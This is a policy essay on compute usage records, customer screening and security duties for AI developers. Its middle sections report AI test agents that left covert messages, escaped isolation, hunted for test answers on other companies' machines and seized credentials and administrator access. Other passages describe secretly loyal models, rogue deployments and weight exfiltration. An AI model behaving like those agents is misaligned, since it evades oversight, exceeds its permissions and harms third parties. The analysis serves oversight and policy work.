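ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accuses a former doctoral intern, Tian Keyu, of tampering with code for an AI training project in June and July 2024. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August and sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

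Accounts of the damage differ. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes an attack on the infrastructure for training ByteDance's large language model, while TechNode reports the company's claim that Tian disrupted one research project and no official product. The press doesn't seem to have reported a verdict in ByteDance's lawsuit. In December 2024, a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*.

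If the allegations are true, ByteDance's own usage records might have contained a clue. Sabotaged training jobs can crash and restart, or run for weeks without improving, and a team that kept using its full allocation without results would eventually attract attention. But failed runs are common in honest research too. An outside provider would have seen that the chips were in use and that ByteDance was paying for them. The colleagues whose experiments kept going wrong were best placed to notice, and ByteDance dismissed the accused insider within about two months of the first alleged tampering.

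### Stealing the compute itself

Usage records should work best for catching employees who use their company's chips without permission. The documented cases are small and mostly involve cryptocurrency mining, which turns computing power into money.

Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, a Minnesota e-commerce company, in February 2020. According to the US Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty*, he used the company's accounts to mine cryptocurrency between December 2020 and May 2021. He is a borderline insider because he had already left. MEXC's *Cryptojacking Scandal* (2025), a news item on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, says he mined $5,895 worth of Ethereum on Digital River's Amazon cloud account, and a judge gave him three years' probation and ordered him to repay more than $45,000.

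Even weekly identity checks by Amazon would not have caught the mining, because the account did belong to Digital River. Both companies had access to usage records showing consumption that no Digital River project could explain, yet the mining went on for about five months. Amazon had little reason to question a bill that its customer was paying, but Digital River could have asked its own staff what the machines were doing.

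People in government have also mined cryptocurrency at work. In 2017, a former employee of the US Federal Reserve's board received a $5,000 fine and probation for mining bitcoin on one of the board's servers, according to Cryptonewz (2019). Cryptonewz's *S Korean Government Agency Director ‘Ran Crypto Mining Server at Work’* reports that auditors from the council that oversees South Korea's state research institutes found that a director at a food research institute had built a mining server from 12 stolen graphics chips. This is the only one of these employee cases in which outsiders are known to have found the misuse, and they found it through an audit.

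At a frontier developer, a thief could take far more without standing out. Someone who diverted one percent of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example for 60 days would take 1.44 million chip-hours, worth about $2.9 million at $2 each. A one percent loss is small enough to pass for broken chips and idle time. At 40 percent of peak speed, the diverted chips would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold, so an outsider who received only reports of runs above the threshold would not learn of the theft. The company's records would reveal it if they divided usage by team and someone asked each team to account for its share.

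### When the leaders are the insiders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, worry about much bigger misuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they argue that a handful of people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

They argue that people who want to seize power have always needed help from soldiers, who can refuse to shoot, and officials, who can refuse to sign or can leak the plan. AI systems able to do those jobs would remove that obstacle if they obeyed one person. The head of an AI company could also have a model trained to be secretly loyal to him, which would pass its safety tests and then act on his behalf once the army or the government relied on it. Or he could keep the best models for himself and a few allies and use them for hacking, persuasion and strategy before anyone else had anything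 comparable.

There are good reasons to doubt this scenario. It needs AI that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, and governments that hand over those jobs without adequate checks. It is much less likely if several developers have models of similar strength, since rivals and governments could then use their own models to spot or resist an attempt. A model's secret loyalty would also have to survive testing and stay hidden from the engineers who trained it. Probably the best answer from Davidson and colleagues is that the more of a company's research AI does, the fewer people have to know about the loyalty. But one of their suggested remedies, giving more parties access to the most capable systems, would make other kinds of misuse easier.

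An identity check would not catch misuse by insiders. The 2024 proposal's check on Meta would have ended by identifying Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's controlling shareholder. If the worry were that he might misuse the company's models, confirming his identity would not address it.

The company's own usage record wouldn't help much either. A chief executive planning something like this could have the project filed under a dull name, or decide who can read the log. An outsider's copy adds the most in this case, because the executive can't edit it. But the copy's value depends on how much compute the plan needs.

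Training a secret loyalty into an existing model might take a tiny share of a company's chips, and it wouldn't be visible in the company's total compute use. Running thousands of copies of a powerful private model for months would take far more, and an official who saw a large block of chips doing work the company wouldn't explain could start asking questions before the plan was complete. The official would still have trouble telling this misuse from ordinary work, since a developer like Anthropic uses most of its compute internally. The records would need to break down compute use by project, and somebody would have to test whether the project descriptions were accurate.

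### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were supposed to be isolated while they took a test of hacking skills. They found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and went looking for the test's answers on other companies' machines. OpenAI calls this a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued something their developers didn't want.

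The signs appeared about two months before the break-in. OpenAI's account and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a message for other agents | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team saw it, but the security leaders who handled the July outage didn't know its significance |
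| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage | The security team made repairs, and testing resumed |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |

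Hugging Face caught the break-in before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether OpenAI was affected. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help canceling some stolen credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them. This was how OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own agents, nine days after the break-in began.

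OpenAI would have passed an identity check, since it was the customer. Requiring a legal entity behind each account, as Egan and Heim suggested, would not have helped either, because these agents didn't need to rent anything. They used OpenAI's machines, and used credentials belonging to real people and companies to get access elsewhere.

A very detailed usage record might have contained a clue. OpenAI says the agents that drove the incident used an enormous amount of compute and kept working on tasks that looked impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. A log of compute per task would probably have shown much of it going to unsolved tasks, but on a test of very hard problems, that could also have meant the models were trying hard. A log of chip-hours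 per team would have shown a cybersecurity evaluation, as OpenAI had scheduled.

An outside provider would have known even less. OpenAI rents most of its computing, so providers already had records of its usage, but according to the published accounts, security staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face made the discoveries. Even a perfect monthly report would have arrived too late, because the agents spread from one foothold to several of Hugging Face's clusters in a single weekend.

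An outside copy could still be useful if agents tampered with the evidence. Axios reports that during the incident, agents obtained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with that much access might be able to alter the company's logs, but it would have a harder time changing a bill that another company had already issued.

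### Were OpenAI's agents unusual?

Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta also said, within weeks, that their models had hacked real-world systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's July 30 disclosure covered three organizations and tests going back to April. Some of those intrusions may have gone undisclosed for more than three months.

crypto.jobs' *AI Agent Diverts Training Resources to Mine Crypto in Security Breach* (2026) reports that an agent connected to Alibaba moved chips from training to cryptocurrency mining, though a recruitment site is weak evidence for such a claim. In the case it describes, the chips belonged to an approved job and were busy, so a simple count would have looked normal. But mining might well stand out in the hardware measurements that Heim and colleagues would use to tell training from inference.

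The most systematic evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down, though it expected that to change substantially within months.

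Among kinds of agent misuse, usage records are best suited to catching rogue deployments, because the agents have to run somewhere. If a company compared every busy chip with a list of approved jobs, any chip in use without one would stand out. The difficulty is again size. At the end of 2025, Meta's AI lab was using the equivalent of roughly a million H100s, so agents running on 100 of them would be a ten-thousandth of the total. Only Meta could search in that much detail, and the comparison would still miss agents hiding inside an approved job, as OpenAI's did.

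### The case for internal controls

People who prefer access controls and whistleblowers can point out that the useful information was inside the company in nearly every case. Google could have limited which files an engineer could copy, or reacted when he copied hundreds. ByteDance could have required a second person to approve changes to shared code. Digital River could have closed a departing employee's access. These measures cost much less than a national system of usage records, and they can stop misuse before it happens, whereas the records usually help explain it afterwards.

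The Hugging Face incident also supports them. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in late May and again on June 27 but misjudged them, and an outside record of chip-hours would have been a vaguer signal than those. The company has since introduced automated alerts for dangerous behavior. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which is faster than any provider working from billing data could respond.

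OpenAI also says that its current system, which monitors the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the system's ability to spot this kind of behavior after studying the incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one. The company already had strong safeguards for models it offered to customers but hadn't applied all of them to its internal tests. The screening proposals that cover only "customers" leave a similar gap.

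Internal controls are weakest against the people who run them. A chief executive can grant himself access and replace a security chief who objects, so internal detection of misuse by leaders depends on whistleblowers. California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly to those whose job is assessing or managing those risks. An infrastructure engineer who noticed a block of chips being used strangely might not qualify. Whistleblowing also requires people who know about the misuse, and Davidson and colleagues fear that AI will leave fewer of them.

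Outside investigators can make up for some of this if the company lets them see enough. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes both warnings that staff had missed. METR's earlier study was also limited, because a company could have withdrawn quietly before approving the release of its private information. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least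 review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The law could require such a log. Banks must report suspected crimes by their own staff, and a similar duty for AI developers could cover agents as well as employees. Like the banking rule, this duty would miss anything a company doesn't notice or won't admit.

Usage records could make whistleblowing more effective. Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that a company is using 20,000 chips for a project it denies having. If the company rents the chips from Amazon, the regulator can ask Amazon whether they were running. If the chips are in the company's own data center, the regulator has only the engineer's claim and the company's denial, unless someone outside the company already has a copy of the usage records.

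## Does weak security at a large company call for screening it?

Weak security at a large company is a good reason to inspect how it guards its systems, but a customer check wouldn't do that. Well-known American companies get hacked, sometimes through their own carelessness, so a familiar name doesn't prove good security. The best-documented case is a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service in 2023. Microsoft was the provider, and it learned of the intrusion from a customer.

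### The stolen key

The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that studied major hacks. The board found that in May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its victims included Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador in Beijing, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the chip controls.

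Microsoft's mail service lets a user in when the user's browser presents a token, a short piece of data that Microsoft's login system has signed with a secret key. The hackers had one of these keys and could sign tokens themselves. Microsoft had made the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped after that work caused a large outage that year. A separate mistake in the software that checked tokens let a consumer key open business and government accounts. Together, these errors let the hackers reach practically any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

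The State Department noticed the intrusion first. In mid-June, an alert its security staff had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, detected unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. The Commerce Department had no such license, so it couldn't look back at what the hackers had done in its own mailboxes. After State called, Microsoft took about ten days to realize that the hackers were forging tokens.

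When the board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, although it had assigned teams to investigate 46 possible explanations. It had published a probable cause in September 2023. Microsoft soon discovered that it had no evidence for that explanation, but took six months to correct the statement.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board's best evidence is that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected this attack. It also pointed to a separate break-in, disclosed in January 2024, in which Russian intelligence got into Microsoft's corporate email and later some of its source code.

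The board studied email, and it didn't report that anybody took an AI model. Its findings also don't automatically apply to the other known developers. Google linked the same hackers to a 2009 attack on Google itself, and the board says the other major cloud companies have since worked to protect their login systems against that kind of theft. So two equally famous American companies had quite different defenses against the same group.

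### What Microsoft and the government did next

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) claims that the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security program, the Secure Future Initiative, for 11 months. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) reports that three objectives have reached their target, three are near completion and twelve have made significant progress. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Joyce, a member of that board, also credits Microsoft with a significant effort to improve its foundations. The effort is evidently real, but Microsoft sets the objectives and grades itself on them, and the board had just criticized it for leaving an inaccurate public statement in place for months.

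Meanwhile, the government lost its means of checking when the Trump administration removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a memo from the acting secretary of homeland security about "eliminating the misuse of resources". In May 2025, senators asked the department to bring the board back (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) described the board's future as still open that September.

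Members of Congress have since proposed replacements. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes Senator Edward Markey's bill for a five-member investigations board that could subpoena evidence, would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary system for reporting near misses. The old board relied on companies to cooperate, as Microsoft did. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a second, bipartisan proposal in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Either board could investigate a breach at Google even if no one had screened Google first.

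### How well do developers guard their models?

The usual scale for rating an AI developer's security comes from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
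|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state hacking agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

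The group that broke into Microsoft's email had state backing and years of practice, so a developer would probably need SL4 or better to be safe from it. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that reaching it would probably take help from the government's security agencies.

Developers have published some commitments that use this scale or a similar one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends higher RAND levels for models with more dangerous abilities, but that doesn't show that Google has reached them. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It said they weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, whom RAND places at SL3.

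Much of the outside evidence comes from failures, such as the July incident in which OpenAI's own agents read its stored secrets. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports a different weakness, this one in OpenAI's product, that let Xint move OpenAI models' written reasoning from one model to another. The flaw was in compaction, the step that shortens a long session so that the model can keep working. A rival could use such reasoning for distillation, training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. Xint showed that the method worked, but that isn't evidence that a rival had used it.

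Governments have placed security duties directly on developers, whether or not those developers own the machines they use. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report how they protected their training runs and model weights. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to protect the models and the physical infrastructure behind them.

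### Which weaknesses could a customer check touch?

A customer check might have affected one part of the Microsoft intrusion. The hackers worked partly from a virtual server rented from an American company, the kind of server the 2024 cloud proposal was about. Investigators served a legal demand on that company and on June 21 received a copy of the server's disk, which helped them work out what the hackers had done. If the company had verified its customer, the hackers would have needed better false documents or a server elsewhere. But that customer was the hacking group, and verifying Microsoft would not have retired the old key or fixed the software that accepted it.

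The same is true of OpenAI's reasoning flaw. OpenAI could itself check the people who buy access to its models, which might deter a rival from copying them. Its compute suppliers already know who OpenAI is, and verifying its identity again wouldn't fix its software.

An identity check applies to the customer, so once a provider has confirmed that it is dealing with Meta, the result holds for every contract Meta signs. Meta's fame also makes the check quick. Security, however, has to be good at every site that holds the weights, no matter how well known the company is. Google's data centers in Iowa and Singapore may have different guards, staff and network connections. An unknown start-up's data center needs the same protection as Google's if it holds an equally valuable model.

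Exempting the known developers from the first kind of duty therefore needn't exempt them from the second. A badly drafted exemption could remove both duties, for example if it is worded so that a compute rule "does not apply" to listed American companies when that rule also contains the security standards.

### The 2025 rule for trusted operators

American export policy briefly separated the two duties in the Universal Validated End User program, a one-time approval created by the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said the program aimed to give those willing to accept safety and security measures access to large clusters and the best American models. The program grew out of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which had created a trusted status for data centers three months earlier.

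An American headquarters made a company eligible to apply, but Microsoft or Amazon would still have had to meet baseline security requirements, including the controls that the federal government requires of clouds that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of their controlled computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of close allies.

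No company ever had to comply with the security terms. Those obligations were to start on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May 2025, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes in an update. Pillsbury reports that Congress's auditors later found the rule was still on the books because BIS hadn't formally repealed it. The start date for the security terms passed with the rule unrepealed and unenforced.

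The remote-access rule finally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American companies now have an easier route to some foreign sites, since Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions only one condition for their exemption, the monthly report. A company that had to prove its security in 2025 to be trusted in Malaysia can now rely on being headquartered in the United States.

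The 2025 program is a limited precedent for imposing security duties on well-known companies. It covered data centers abroad, where officials worried that other governments could reach the chips and models, and it set no security conditions on data centers in the United States. It also didn't require compute providers to vet anyone, because the government would have assessed each company directly. Commerce could attach a similar condition to the new exemption. It is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

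### Could a provider make security a condition?

There is still a case for involving providers. Heim and colleagues want them to help prevent model theft through shared security standards. Before signing a contract, a provider could refuse to rent out 100,000 chips until the developer encrypts its weights, limits who can copy them and gives its staff hardware login keys. Katten already advises data-center operators to write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts to keep restricted companies out. Operators could use the same clauses to enforce security requirements.

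A provider also runs the network, which a thief must use to steal a model's weights unless they carry them out on a disk. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the provider capped unapproved outbound traffic at ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, giving someone a fair chance to notice.

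This works less well when the developer has other business on the network. If a data center sends out a billion chatbot answers a day at four kilobytes each, that is four terabytes of daily traffic, and a thief who took a month to copy out the weights would add less than 1 percent to it. The provider would have to look at where the traffic goes as well as how much there is. Destinations can also be misleading. Anthropic spreads its work across several clouds, so copies of its models presumably have to travel between them, and Amazon might see a terabyte leaving for Google as routine. Amazon would have to ask Anthropic whether it had approved the transfer.

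The provider may also have weaker security than its customer, as the cloud company did in 2023, when the customer had the good alert. If a law made Microsoft responsible for checking the security of developers on its cloud, a flaw like the 2016 key could still expose a careful developer that had passed every check. So a security standard for rented compute has to apply first to the provider's own buildings and login systems, and then to the parts the developer controls. The board's advice that cloud companies include basic access logs at no extra charge would also help, because a developer needs those logs to monitor its weights on somebody else's machines.

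Most of the case for screening by a provider disappears when the developer owns the machines. Google's security team already knows the approved transfers and could set conditions for the AI lab, though both answer to the same management. Google also lacks an outside party with something to lose. The State Department caught the email intrusion because the stolen mail was its own, and nobody outside Google is in that position while Google trains Gemini.

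The chip seller is the only supplier left that could impose a condition from outside. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China uses sellers this way. According to the Federal Register, it allows case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if, among other things, the exporter certifies that the buyer "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". Baker McKenzie says the rule also calls for customer checks and safeguards on remote access, so the main concern there seems to be who else might use the chips. Nvidia could ask Meta for similar proof, but it isn't a security inspector and has reason to be lenient with one of its largest customers. Google designs its own TPUs, so no outside chip seller could set conditions on those.

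An inspector or a hired team of attackers could test Google's or Meta's own data centers against a security level such as SL3 or SL4. The law would have to require such tests of whoever holds the model weights, and the requirement would work the same way for a developer that rents its compute.

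## Can officials compare developers without provider records?

Officials could compare developers without provider records if every developer reported its own compute, used the same counting rules and let someone verify the totals. The European Union comes closest to that. No American law currently requires developers to report their compute, and a rule that covered only rented compute would miss about half of what the leading labs use, including most of what Google and Meta use. Provider records would need common counting rules too, because honest estimates based on the same chips and number of days can differ several-fold.

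### What officials would do with the numbers

An inspector can test one data center's security without knowing anything about the others, but applying a legal threshold consistently requires companies to count the same way. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If one company counts its preparatory experiments toward that total and another doesn't, the law could cover one of two nearly identical models and not the other.

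Compute totals would also help investigators who don't know who trained a model. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute is an upper limit on any single job the customer ran. If a model that writes effective malware appeared anonymously on a file-sharing site, and engineers estimated that training it took about 10^26 operations, providers could rule out every customer whose total was too small, which would be nearly all of them. Investigators would also have to consider companies that own enough chips to train the model themselves, and for those they would have only the logs the companies chose to produce.

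Checking a developer's claims is harder. If a developer says its model stayed under 10^26 operations and its bills show that it never had enough chips to exceed that, the claim is true, provided the developer used no other supplier. A bigger bill doesn't prove the claim false, because the developer may have used some of the computing time to answer users' questions or run experiments.

### Rivals with each other's records

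If Congress made compute providers log their outside customers' usage but not their own, Google would keep a log on Anthropic, which is both its customer and its competitor. Amazon and Microsoft would keep logs on Anthropic too. Nobody outside Google would have a log of the chips that trained Gemini.

Logs of rented compute would miss much of the compute that the leading labs use. On Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used about 48 percent of the five leading labs' compute. The labs at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI used the other 52 percent, mostly on their own companies' machines. An official who relied on the logs would conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic were the country's two biggest developers, and would see little of Google DeepMind, which was second.

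The burden would also be uneven. A simple log of chip-hours places little burden on a renter, since its supplier already has the bill. But Heim and colleagues also describe a fuller process, in which customers with enough hardware for frontier training declare what each large job is for, and the provider checks the declaration against measurements of chip activity and network traffic. Anthropic would then be telling three companies with their own models when it was training, while Google's researchers would be telling their colleagues.

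Heim and colleagues expect the measures to have a limited effect on competition because they would reach only a few very large customers. That is less reassuring for those customers, which compete with their suppliers, than for a hospital or a game studio. A developer could avoid the rule by building its own data centers, but only if it had many billions of dollars, so the rule would favor companies that are already rich.

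Extending the duty to in-house compute would give developers the same paperwork whether they own or rent, but Google would still keep the log on itself. If developers reported directly to the government, renters would not have to tell their rivals more than the bill already requires.

### How to count a training run

Heim and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much compute a customer has used. The basic estimate is chips × peak speed × time × utilization, where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Utilization is the hardest part to estimate, because customers would find it very hard to falsify the chip count or the hours. A provider can assume a typical value for it or measure it on the hardware. Electricity use gives only a rough measure, because power doesn't rise in proportion to the work.

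To show what 10^26 operations means in practice, Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7.776 million seconds, which gives

60,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

That is about 60 percent over the threshold. The number of chips that would just reach it is

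10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.34) ≈ 38,000

The footnote with the 60,000 figure doesn't give a peak speed, so it isn't clear where the difference comes from. The figure would be right if utilization were about 21 percent, or if each chip peaked at about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second. The paper's argument doesn't depend on it, because very few customers can rent even 38,000 of these chips. But a company with 45,000 chips that relied on the footnote would have wrongly concluded that it didn't have to report.

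### One block of chips, several totals

The next table starts from the same 60,000 chips and 90 days and changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 34 percent utilization, 16-bit numbers, all use counted | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Chips run at full 16-bit speed throughout | 4.7 × 10^26 |
| Utilization is 21 percent | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| The developer uses 8-bit numbers | 3.2 × 10^26 |
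| Multiplying and then adding counts as one operation, not two | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| Half the work is experiments, and the developer leaves it out | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| Two providers each host half the chips and report separately | 0.8 × 10^26 each |

The 8-bit row reflects that chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 is roughly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A provider that has only the chip-hours doesn't know which format the customer used, so its estimate could be off by a factor of two even before it accounts for utilization. The total processing performance score in American export rules avoids this problem by taking bit length into account, but the 10^26 threshold counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

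Custom chips make errors more likely. Google's Ironwood TPU, announced in 2025, has an advertised peak of about 4.6 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits. That is more than four times the H100's 16-bit speed, but the like-for-like ratio at 8 bits is about 2.3. Officials can correct this mistake by looking up the specifications, but they can't look up what share of peak speed Google's engineers achieve in a real training run. If Google trains on its own machines, there is no supplier to ask.

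Commerce tried to settle some of these questions in a rule it proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Multiplying two numbers and adding a third would count as two operations. Companies would have to state a cluster's peak speed "without sparsity". Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, so its maker can advertise a speed twice as high. Training would include fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a model that already works.

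Even so, the federal proposal and California's SB 53 could classify the same model differently. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the main training and another 4 × 10^25 on a separate run of reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding good answers. SB 53 counts both, so the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 is over the law's 10^26 threshold. The federal proposal applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26, so the developer could have argued that it had conducted two runs, each below the threshold.

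Experiments cause a similar difficulty. A failed run that teaches the researchers something contributes to the final model's development, but nothing from it ends up in the weights. A provider could try to separate experiments from final runs by how the hardware behaves. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software identified which of ten model designs a job used with 95 percent accuracy. They warn that the jobs came from fairly uniform test conditions, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to the government. At that rate, a provider with 200 large jobs a quarter would make about ten mistakes each quarter.

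The developer can do this sorting better. It knows the number format, the measured utilization, which jobs belonged to which model and which cloud each job ran on. Adding up every supplier's logs for Anthropic would give a decent figure for all the compute Anthropic rented, including compute for chatbot traffic. To work out how much went to one model, officials would need Anthropic's own job records. Provider logs are more useful for checking a developer's report than for replacing it, because they give a good upper limit on what the developer can have done but a poor measure of what it did.

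### What Washington collected

The US government briefly collected reports from developers. On January 26, 2024, acting under Biden's executive order and the Defense Production Act, Commerce issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The September proposal would have made the reports regular. An American company would have had to email the department every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same requirement would have applied to a company that acquired a very large cluster, which the 2023 order had also covered. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

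These duties would have applied to Google and Anthropic alike, whoever owned the chips, so the proposal is a better basis for comparing developers than any log of rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the information would help ensure that the technology was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried a limited risk of misuse. Its questions had to cover training plans, the protection and ownership of weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They didn't have to cover the number of operations, although the department could have added it.

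The proposal also had no way to detect false answers. If a company left something out, officials could return the form and give the company 14 days to respond. Heim and colleagues had already complained that the Defense Production Act offered no clear way to check compliance, but the Act does allow the government to inspect a company's books, records and premises and to take sworn testimony. Commerce could have included spot checks in the rule but didn't.

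In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds at all. The objection is reasonable when compute is used to decide which models are dangerous, for the reasons Ball and Ramakrishnan give. It is weaker against asking how much compute a company used, which is worth knowing even if it is a poor guide to danger.

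The rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which is based on a copy from that November, still listed it as proposed. Two months later Trump revoked the order behind it. Commerce doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the text, but the quarterly reports never began. The survey was done only once, and the Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential.

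### Brussels asks for the number

The EU's AI Act requires a developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe to document the computational resources used to train it, such as the number of operations, along with the training time and energy consumed. The developer must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. If the model passes 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. (The Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", which has nothing to do with renting out chips.)

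The Commission has also issued guidelines on how to count compute. Developers can use the same hardware-based estimate, multiplying chips, time, peak speed and utilization, or one based on the model's design. Under the guidelines, they should include fine-tuning before release and compute used to generate artificial training data, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent. That margin is generous, but much narrower than the spread in the table above.

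The duty applies to American companies whether or not they own their machines, so the best official record of how much compute went into Gemini or Claude is probably in Brussels. American officials have no automatic right to see that record. A model that a company uses only internally may never trigger the duty, so officials could miss a developer's most capable system.

The checks on developers' reported compute are also incomplete. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, and it can demand documents and evaluate models directly. But the Act doesn't require cloud companies to confirm a customer's figure. An evaluation measures a model's capabilities, which can be nearly the same in models whose training compute differs several times over, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.

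### The states and the White House accord

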